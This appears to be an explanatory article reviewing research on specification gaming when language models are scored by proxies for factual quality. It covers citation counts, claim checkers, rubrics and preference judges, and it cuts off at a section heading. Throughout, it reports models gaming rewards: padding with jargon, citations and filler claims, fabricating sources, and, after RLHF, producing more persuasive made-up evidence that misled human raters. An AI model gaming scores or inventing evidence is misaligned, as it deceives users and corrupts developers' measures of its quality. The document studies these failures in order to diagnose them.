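# Specification gaming under proxy scoring rules for factual claims and evidence

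## What is a proxy score for claims and evidence, and how is it gamed?

Developers of language models need to score answers, both to grade finished models and to train new ones. For factual questions, they mostly want answers to be true and well supported, but no program can measure that directly. So they use a proxy score, a measurable stand-in such as the number of sources an answer cites, the share of its claims that pass a check, or the verdict of a judge (a person or another model). Specification gaming means scoring well on the proxy while doing worse, or no better, on what it stands for. Many researchers call this reward hacking.

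Suppose someone asks whether the naked eye can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. One answer says in a single line that it can't, because the wall is only a few metres wide, far too narrow to make out from that distance. Another says yes in 200 words and cites four nonexistent studies, attributed to named scientists at named institutes. If the score is one point per citation plus one point per fifty words, the wrong answer gets 8 points and the right answer gets less than 1.

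A capable judge that reads both answers does better than this, but still makes many mistakes. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, built 500 such pairs from a benchmark of questions that invite common falsehoods. A language model added invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and left the right answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer in 78.8% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 71.2%, and Gemma 4 in 51.0%, which is about chance. The added citations and jargon probably caused a good part of these errors, though some may be due to ignorance. A warning about false authority in the judge's instructions corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors without adding any knowledge of the subject.

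### From a score to a trained model

In reinforcement learning the model is a policy, a rule for choosing outputs, and the number it receives for each output is the reward. The policy writes some answers, the score rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, whatever raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. Three algorithms come up again and again in this field:

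- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) compares each answer's reward with a learned estimate of the reward to expect, and restrains how far each update moves the policy.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops that estimate and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

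GRPO assigns each answer the advantage (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards in its group. Suppose the reward is the number of citations and four sampled answers contain 0, 0, 0 and 4. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.73, so the answer with citations gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The update then favours the answer with citations, whether or not it is true.

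Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition: optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their test for whether this could happen compares policies two at a time. Write J(π) for the reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

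J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but is a loss. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 although it is worth twice as much. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it never scores a worse result above a better one.

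This standard is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the full set of policies, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of the two is constant. Almost every score in use fails, including good ones, because a bad switch between policies only has to exist, even if training would never find it. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict definition. It also comes closer to telling a developer whether training made the model worse. Everyday use of the term is looser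 still, and covers a model whose score rises while its truthfulness stays the same.

A metric's correlation with quality before training is only limited evidence that it will remain reliable during training. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* that a learned metric can perform very well on data like its training data and still assign high rewards to undesirable patterns, which reinforcement learning then amplifies. The metric may have learned a coincidental pattern in its training data, or the policy may drift towards texts unlike any in that data.

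### Four families of score

The simplest scores count surface features, which a program can detect without understanding the text. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), for instance, rewarded a legal model for citations, legal jargon and length. Such a score measures form rather than the expertise its designer wants to measure. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and rebuttals, includes a milder version that rewards citations for matching the reference list, with no duplicates or numbers out of order. That reward rose from −0.93 to 0.82 in the first 100 training steps and then settled just below 0.8. Matching the reference list is a reasonable requirement, but a model can learn to meet it without learning to find sources that support its sentences.

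A claim-by-claim check scores an answer's content by splitting it into T separate claims, comparing each with an evidence source such as an encyclopaedia or a set of search results, and counting the S claims that the source supports. The simplest score is factual precision, S/T, so an answer with nine supported claims out of ten gets 0.9. This score measures agreement with the source, whereas the designer wants the claims to be true and usually also worth making.

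A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader ticks off one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is 1 if the grader finds it satisfied and 0 if not. The rubric measures coverage of the listed points, while the designer wants a good answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to verified correctness or to things it should avoid. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a strong grader. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, and judges from the same model families who worked without the rubric preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale the trained model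 gained 1.07 in completeness and lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. The grader was applying the list well enough, which leaves the list itself as the likelier culprit, though Mahmoud and colleagues present this link as a correlation and not as a proven cause.

In the fourth family, the score is a judge's verdict on which of two answers is better, or which of two copies of a model won a debate in training. The designer wants the verdict to identify the better-founded answer, but it measures which answer persuaded the judge. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public on answers by models with web search. They fitted a statistical model in which a positive coefficient means that a feature is associated with winning. Length had a coefficient of 0.334 and the number of citations 0.209.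 For a subset of about 800 conversations, they also had a language model check whether each cited page supported its claim. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations were nearly the same, at 0.285 and 0.273. These are correlations from ordinary use, so they do not prove that adding irrelevant links wins votes, but training on such votes would do little to teach a model to prefer supporting citations over irrelevant ones.

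Judges do not always prefer more citations. *SciArena* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gathered votes from researchers on answers about the scientific literature, and these voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attached. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons, in which the voters could look up the cited sources. One standard deviation more variety in the sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while one standard deviation more citations lowered it by 3.5. Four language models judging the same pairs without the sources favoured variety even more than the researchers did. Their preferences on the number of citations varied, with one marking down heavily cited answers by 12.8 points and two showing no significant preference. The public and expert votes differ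 in the questions, the voters and the statistical controls, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

### Five properties that scores confuse

Five properties underlie all four families. A good factual answer has all five, but any single claim can have some without the others. The examples in the table come from imaginary answers to the question about the Great Wall.

| Property | The question it settles | A claim that lacks it |
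|---|---|---|
| True | Is the world as the claim describes it? | "The wall is visible from the Moon", in line with an old schoolbook that the checker uses |
| Supported | Does the checker's evidence source back the claim? | A correct figure for the wall's width that the checker's encyclopaedia leaves out |
| Relevant | Does the claim bear on what the person asked? | "The wall has many watchtowers" |
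| Informative | Does it add anything the person did not already have? | "The Moon is a long way from China" |
| Cited to a source that exists | Could a reader find the cited work? | A correct width, credited to an invented journal article |

The schoolbook claim is supported but false, and the encyclopaedia example is true but unsupported, so a claim check can err in both directions. The claims about the watchtowers and the distance to the Moon are filler, which a checker will pass even though it doesn't help the person who asked. A citation can be fabricated, meaning that the work does not exist, or unsupportive, meaning that the work exists but does not back the claim. A database lookup catches only the fabricated kind.

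Judges confuse these properties even when they have the relevant facts. When Yin and colleagues asked models to review their own verdicts for bias, the reviewing model typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the winning answer was relevant to the question. A fake citation can also hurt a claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) attached fabricated citations to true claims and found that all seven models it tested became more likely to deny the correct fact, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. A judge that relies on citations to assess truth can therefore accept false claims or reject true ones.

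### The over-optimisation curve

A flawed score can still be useful for a while. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "gold" score instead. They used its preferences on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

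They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

with α and β depending on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps going up. For best-of-n the peak lies at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, which is a better test than a good fit after the fact. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. A penalty on moving away from the starting policy acted only like stopping early. The big caveat is that the gold score is itself a model's opinion, so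 the curve describes a gap between two models and not directly a loss of truth.

Random error in the proxy would not produce this shape. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score still raises true quality on average, though by less than the score increases. For quality to fall, the errors must be of a different kind, such as a consistent bias, which a policy can learn to exploit because, unlike random noise, it is predictable. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, where the bias includes things like a preference for long answers, and defines hacking as optimisation that increases the bias while true quality stalls or drops.

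Later work finds the same pattern elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, and found that correcting for length did not prevent the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the divergence that training allows. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only about doubles the amount of safe optimisation.

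The quality of the grader matters as well. In the medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with a weak grader peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the last checkpoint. But judges without a rubric ranked this second model below its own starting point, so whether it appears to have started getting worse depends on which measure is used for true quality.

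## Do models pile up and invent sources when citations are rewarded?

Rewarding citations could make a model cite more and invent sources. Sahoo and Shenk included citations in the reward and measured how the model changed, but did not look up its citations in a case database. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, checked about 40,000 citations from open models, but had no control over the rewards used to train them. So neither study shows directly that rewarding citations makes a model invent them.

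### Training a model to sound like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The prompt told the model to read a scenario and finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". They used GRPO with the reward

r = 1.0·c + 0.7·j + 0.3·w,

where c stands for citations, j for legal jargon and w for length in words. Each is a standardised value: the number of standard deviations by which the output exceeds the untrained model's average, with a cap at 3 in either direction. A right answer earned nothing, and neither did giving an answer at all.

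They trained on 476 questions and tested on 320 others:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with a missing answer counted as wrong | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of outputs with a properly formatted answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per output | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per output | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per output | 107 | 193 |

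The model produced about eleven times as many citations as before, but still averaged less than one per output. Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks and reached zero on nine. The missing answers account for the whole fall, since 0.109 × 0.657 is about 0.072.

It is hard to tell whether the model also got worse at law. The 0.657 figure is based on only about 35 answers, with a 95% interval from 49% to 79%. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the 20.0% was one right answer out of five. The untrained model also had little legal skill to lose, since it was barely better than a coin toss.

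The output limit could explain the missing answers. Sahoo and Shenk cut every output off at 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The average output had 136 tokens near the start of training, about 250 over the second half, and exactly 256 at the end. The reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. The prompt asked for the answer last, so an output that ran into the limit lost it. The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may only have learned to keep writing until it was cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell which. Testing the trained model again with a larger limit would distinguish the two explanations without further training.

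Length had the smallest weight of the three features but probably did the most harm, because the longer text displaced the answer. By the paper's figures, one standard deviation of length is about 67 words, so the extra 86 words added only about 0.4 points to the reward. The average reward rose much more, from −0.35 at step 15 to about 1.0 over the second half of training, so citations and jargon must have accounted for most of the gain.

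The decline also began early. On the smaller test set, accuracy fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.440 at step 30 and 0.333 at step 45 of 476. There is no sign of the initial improvement that Gao and colleagues measured, which makes sense because the reward was unrelated to correctness.

### Is it optimal never to answer?

Sahoo and Shenk call the result the Saul Goodman effect, after the television lawyer, and offer a proof that it is not just an accident of training. They assume that a text's surface features do not depend on whether it commits to an answer. They then show that a policy that never answers scores at least as high as any policy with the same average features, and strictly higher than a policy that sometimes gives short answers. They conclude that abstaining is the optimal response to any surface-feature score that does not penalise it.

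This conclusion is too strong. The reward depends only on the features, so two policies that produce the same features get the same reward. A long essay full of citations therefore scores almost the same with or without a final line reading "Answer: Yes". Under the actual formula, that line adds about 0.01 points because it makes the essay two words longer.

The strict part of the result compares a long text without an answer to a short text with one. The short text scores lower because it is short, and "I cannot say" would score lower for the same reason, even though it commits to nothing. The proof therefore shows that length, jargon and citations are rewarded. An optimal policy could answer all of the questions, none of them, or any share in between.

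If including an answer doesn't affect the reward, the reward alone can't explain why training would remove answers. The token limit could be the reason. Sahoo and Shenk note that once outputs reach the limit, the answer line takes up tokens that could otherwise earn a reward for length. Replacing that line would gain very little, though, because its words add length too. A model probably loses more by leaving enough room to be sure the answer fits before the cut-off.

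The remedies Sahoo and Shenk propose fit this explanation. A developer could ask for the answer first, stop rewarding extra length well below the token limit, and subtract at least 0.5 points for a missing answer. Rewarding correct answers would also help. Any positive reward would make it worthwhile to add a correct answer to a given essay, but a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, against about 1.0 for a typical output late in training. A correct answer would therefore have to be worth more than 2 points for the short version to score as well. Sahoo and Shenk did not test any of these changes, and their results come from one model, one set of weights and one random seed.

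### Were the legal citations real?

Sahoo and Shenk's workshop abstract described 89.3% of the citations after training as structurally implausible hallucinations. But in their full paper, all 12 case names that their program found in the trained model's outputs on the 84-question test set passed the plausibility check. The average plausibility score was only 0.107 because every output without a readable citation counted as 0. The 89.3% figure equals 1 minus 0.107, so it seems mostly to have measured how many outputs contained no citation.

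Passing the check means little, though, because a case name passes if each party's name has at least three characters. The most common name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, which suggests a memorised pattern. *Bowers v. Hardy* looks like a corruption of the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. *Shoe v. Washington* is probably the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*, whose name the extraction program shortened. Only a database lookup could show how many of the 12 were fabricated, and 12 would be too few to give a reliable rate.

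Sahoo and Shenk had also built a separate score to detect outputs that merely look lawyerly, but in practice it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every output scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A monitor based mainly on a feature that the reward also measures will tend to fail once the model starts to exploit that feature.

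A model that can search has real documents to cite, so it can pile up citations without inventing any. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains a search agent with a reward for citing documents that together contain every step needed to reach the answer. The agent could easily exploit this by citing every document the search returned, which the paper calls "citation hacking", so a judge also gives a penalty of up to 1 for irrelevant citations. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a system that writes research reports, the reward includes the share of cited identifiers that lead to a stored text and a judge's rating of whether the texts support the claims. Because the first part is a share, one valid citation scores as high on it as ten. These designs are precautions, and they don't show how often a model would have used the exploit.

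### Asking models for sources

Naboulsi approached the problem from the other end and asked whether existing models fabricate more citations after post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The study was pre-registered: Naboulsi published the hypotheses and the planned analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic literature and medical literature, with 100 questions of each of three kinds in every field:

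- Some ask about well-known works that a competent model should be able to name.
- Some ask about obscure works, which exist but have fewer than 50 citations, so that a model is unlikely to have memorised them.
- Some ask about works that do not exist, so every specific citation in reply is a fabrication. Naboulsi searched several databases for near matches before accepting a question of this kind.

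The main argument depends on the obscure works. If a model invents a source only because it cannot recall one, it should behave much the same on obscure works and nonexistent ones. Naboulsi predicted that if rewards drive fabrication, post-training would increase it most on obscure works, where a real answer exists but the model cannot recall it.

The first round used 12 checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training), four from each of three open models. The models were Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The four checkpoints were the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), a version trained on preferences, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two academic citations, one asked for a long and thorough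 answer without mentioning sources, and one stated that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation.

Post-trained models fabricated at least one citation in 39.5% of answers to the neutral prompt, 47.1% when the prompt asked for a long answer, and 68.9% when it asked for citations. So longer answers account for only about a quarter of the increase seen with the citation prompt, and the rest comes with the request for sources.

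Base models went in the opposite direction, from 15.8% to 2.5%. They follow instructions poorly and mostly cited nothing, so the drop is not a sign of caution. Across all prompts, the OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final release.

Naboulsi then added three more checkpoints: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the base and final versions of Qwen2.5-72B. The result for post-trained models hardly changed, with estimated rates of 35.2% under the neutral prompt and 74.9% under the request for citations. But the Qwen base model behaved like the post-trained ones, and its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi has no explanation for this. A model labeled "base" does not necessarily behave like a raw text predictor.

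### The main prediction failed

Fabrication rose steeply with post-training, but it rose for all three kinds of question. Naboulsi measured how much more it rose on obscure works than on well-known ones, using an odds ratio per training stage, where 1 means no difference. The ratio was 1.09 with 12 checkpoints (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21) and 0.93 with 15 (0.86 to 1.01), so if anything fabrication rose less on obscure works.

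The first of these failures is not very informative, because with so few checkpoints the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. The second test had an 83% chance of detecting its predicted effect at the usual significance threshold, but only 69% at the stricter threshold the plan required to correct for multiple tests. Naboulsi treats the second failure as evidence against the idea that fabrication concentrates on obscure works, which seems fair.

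The timing of the rise is also hard to explain by reward alone. Compared with the base models, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times as high both after preference training and in the final release. Most of the increase therefore came during supervised fine-tuning, when the model copies examples and receives no reward. Rewards could still have acted indirectly, if people or models chose the example answers partly because they looked well sourced, but the study has no evidence on this.

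Some of the fabrication also follows simply from citing more, because Naboulsi counts an answer as fabricating if even one of its citations is fake. Suppose half of a model's citations are fake, each independently of the others. An answer with one citation then contains a fake 50% of the time, and an answer with two does so 75% of the time, even though the citations are no less reliable. Across all 15 checkpoints, the odds ratio comparing the request's effect on post-trained and base models was 6.75, and it dropped to 2.28 when Naboulsi held the number of citations constant. Naboulsi warns that this doesn't cleanly separate the effect of citing more from the rest, since the request itself changes the number of citations. Still, a good part of the problem seems to be that these models give more sources when asked and invent many of them.

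### Would a naive score prefer the fabricating models?

To test whether a plausible proxy would reward this behaviour, Naboulsi built a simple preference model from four features of an answer: how many citations it has, whether they are in a standard format, and whether the author names and the places of publication look plausible. None of the features measured whether a source exists. Naboulsi fitted the model to 14,400 answers from Tülu 3 and tested it on 3,600 pairs from OLMo 2, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final release. It ranked the final release's answer higher in 85.8% of pairs.

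Almost all of that preference came from the number of citations. Among the 904 pairs in which both answers had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%, and 856 of those pairs were ties. So convincing-looking references added almost nothing extra to the model's scores.

This makes the reward explanation plausible but gives it little direct support. Half of the 14,400 answers came from post-trained models. If the preference model learned to tell the two halves apart, as the design suggests, its preference for post-trained answers was partly built in. Naboulsi did not test a reward model that any developer had used in training. The experiment does show that scoring answers by their number of sources, without looking the sources up, would have favoured the models that fabricate more.

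### Learned from reward, or following instructions?

One possible explanation is that post-training rewarded models for answers that look well sourced, so they learned to produce sources whether or not they had any. This fits the overall rise in fabrication and the large effect of mentioning citations. Ordinary grading may also encourage fabrication by giving credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance.

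The rival explanation does not require models to exploit a reward. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model that reliably complies with "give two sources" but cannot look anything up will invent sources when it can't recall real ones. The prompt about long answers does not rule this out, because it controls for length, not compliance.

The instruction-following reading looks somewhat stronger on the present evidence. It explains why fabrication rose on all kinds of question, and why most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning. It also fits the results of the fourth prompt, in which Naboulsi told the models that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation. The share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9% across the 12 checkpoints, so the models also followed an instruction to hold back. Both readings could be partly true, since a reward for looking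 well sourced could strengthen a habit that began with following instructions.

Inability may not be the whole explanation either. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B while it wrote citations. The classifier separated fabricated citations from real ones on unseen questions with a score of 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance at this task. The activations therefore contain some information that could help a model abstain, although Naboulsi cautions that this does not mean the model knows a citation is fake.

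Separating the two readings requires an experiment that changes the reward, as Naboulsi says. One could train three copies of a model from the same checkpoint, using the same prompts and length limits. The first would be rewarded for every citation, the second only for citations that a database confirms, and the third would have no citation term in its reward. Researchers would then ask each copy for exactly two sources and measure the share of citations that are fake. If reward drives fabrication, the copy rewarded for every citation should invent a larger share than the copy with no citation term. The shares should be similar if instruction-following is enough to explain the fabrication. Since so much of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning, it would also be worth varying whether the example answers contain citations.

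The size of Naboulsi's effects is less certain than their direction. A language model with web search made most of the judgements about which citations were fake, and only Naboulsi labelled citations to check it. On 150 citations, chosen to include many fabrications, the whole checking process had a weighted accuracy of 71.9% and found 78.1% of the fakes. The model also became stricter during the project. It labelled 36.9% of the citations it examined as fabricated in the first period and 49.1% in the second, and the rate stayed at about that level even after its searching had recovered. Naboulsi found no sign that this change affected some training stages more than others.

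The originally planned analysis also counted too many citations as real, so Naboulsi reports results with and without a correction. With the correction, asking for citations raised fabrication by 28.4 percentage points more than asking for a long answer did. Without it, the difference was 12.6 points. Both figures favour the same conclusion, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the correction. The study tested only open models with between 8 and 72 billion parameters, so it does not show how the strongest current systems behave. It also does not show how models do when they can search.

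### Do people reward citations?

Many rewards in training come from human preferences, so it matters whether people like citations for their own sake. Public votes collected by Miroyan and colleagues suggest that they do, since voters favoured answers with more citations even when the citations were irrelevant. The effects are modest. An answer with one unit more citations on the study's standardised scale wins about 55% of the time instead of 50%, and an answer one unit longer wins about 58%.

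Even citations that contradicted their claims were not significantly associated with losing. Voters apparently did not read most of the links, or did not mind what they found there. After controlling for the number of citations, responses that linked to technology sites, community blogs and social media were more likely to win, while those that linked to Wikipedia were more likely to lose. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about recent events. That would be a sensible reason to prefer other sources, so superficial bias doesn't explain all of these votes.

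These votes yield only correlations, whereas a randomised experiment can show what citations cause. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran one for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each of their 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how far they trusted its replies. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Some of those who saw citations got links relevant to the answer, and others got links drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

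Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust even when they were random, though random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. Five citations earned no more trust than one, which seems to conflict with the votes that Miroyan and colleagues analysed. The settings may explain the difference, since people can see that one answer has more links when they compare two side by side, but not when they rate a single answer.

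People also rarely moved the mouse over a citation's number to see the link's address, doing so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. Those who checked trusted the answer less, perhaps because they found bad citations or because people who already had doubts were more likely to check. Either way, ratings like these would do little to reward a model for citing a real source rather than an invented one with a believable address.

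### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when such ratings become the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model to predict people's judgements, then training the language model to score well on it. Wen and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about long stories by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. They then gave 35 people three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right.

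The experiment used two reward models, one trained on judgements of this kind of question and the other on general votes on chatbot answers. Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6.0 percentage points with the first and 9.4 with the second, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. On programming tasks, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

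Wen and colleagues found that the model tended to fabricate evidence both before and after RLHF. The fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer before RLHF, but afterwards they were better at convincing people, for instance by offering made-up statistics in support of the chosen answer. RLHF therefore seems to have made fabrication more persuasive, but Wen and colleagues do not show that it caused the fabrication or made it more common.

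In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the story experiments. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them to a few hundred before the model saw them. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model did not see the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. When the model could not find the right answer and the reward model could not check it, there was little to learn except how to sound convincing. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

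They then repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but removed the full stories, accuracy barely exceeded chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. Access to the full stories therefore explains most of the improvement, but the newer model or the reasoning may have helped stop the reward hacking.

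Wen and colleagues replied to Chandna and colleagues that limited information is realistic in human evaluation. This is partly right, since people often rate answers without reading the source. But Wen and colleagues' paper does not mention the missing stories, and a developer would normally give the model the text it has to answer questions about. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much standard RLHF misleads people.

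The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming tasks, they found that the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain a model with that fixed. Their 72% figure is the model's accuracy. It does not measure how often people believed wrong answers, so the 28% that were wrong could still be unusually convincing.

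The original results are still informative about a narrower case, in which the grader has no access to the evidence. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and when those models were wrong, they misled people far less often. A grader that counts citations without opening them is much like the reward model that was not given the story, because it can detect that evidence is present but not whether it is real.

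## Why does checking every claim still reward padding?

Checking each claim avoids the most obvious fault of counting citations, since an invented figure no longer earns a point just for having a reference. But the checker examines claims one at a time, so a model can still raise its score by adding useless claims that pass the check.

### How a checker splits and verifies an answer

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) introduced the method that later checkers adapted. It breaks biographies written by language models into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes one claim about her birthplace and one about her prizes. Scoring whole sentences would be too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

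In the automatic version, a language model lists the atomic facts and a search program finds Wikipedia passages for each one. A second model reads the passages and judges whether the fact is true. The score is the share of facts judged true, averaged over the prompts that the tested model did not decline. Every fact has the same weight, so "Marie Curie was a person" counts as much as "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes."

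Min and colleagues also had people check the facts, and these annotators had a third label for facts irrelevant to the request. They used it for roughly 8 to 15% of facts, depending on the model. The published human scores are supported facts divided by all facts, including irrelevant ones, so an irrelevant fact lowered a model's score. The automatic checker labels each fact only as true or false, so a true but irrelevant fact can raise the score.

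SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, extends the method beyond biographies and checks claims with Google searches. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE reuses FActScore's instructions for splitting, rewrites vague claims to make sense on their own, and then drops claims that are not relevant enough to check. Song and colleagues found that the relevance step also removed claims worth checking, and their own checker, VeriScore, omits it.

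VeriScore instead extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state. A model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with some of the surrounding text for context, and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and a model judges the claim against up to ten search results. A claim counts as supported only if the results back every part of it. Contradicted and undecided claims both count as unsupported.

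Most unsupported claims can't be settled either way. When people checked 320 claims against the search results, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% impossible to settle. Complex claims often end up in this last group. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that winning a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation without showing that one solidified the other. Training on such a score therefore favours simple encyclopaedic statements, even where a more complex one would be true and more useful.

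The splitting step can also create filler by itself. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, SAFE produced four overlapping claims about a museum, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

### Precision, and a target for length

A single safe claim is enough for a perfect factual precision (S/T) of 1.0, so SAFE added a recall term, which VeriScore adopted:

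F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), where P = S/T and R = min(1, S/K).

K is a target number of supported claims. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for each kind of question, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. An answer with no supported claims gets 0.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of K. According to *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in SAFE's original tests, at 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on F1@64 and 66.4 on F1@178. Some evaluations also prompt models for long answers. *FactAlign* (2024) used F1@100 and asked in every prompt for as many details and examples as possible.

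Calling R "recall" is a little misleading. Recall normally means the share of the important facts that an answer covers, whereas R only compares the number of supported claims with a target, so any supported claim counts towards the target, important or not. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and penalises short, direct answers when other models add extra information.

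### Ten candidate claims

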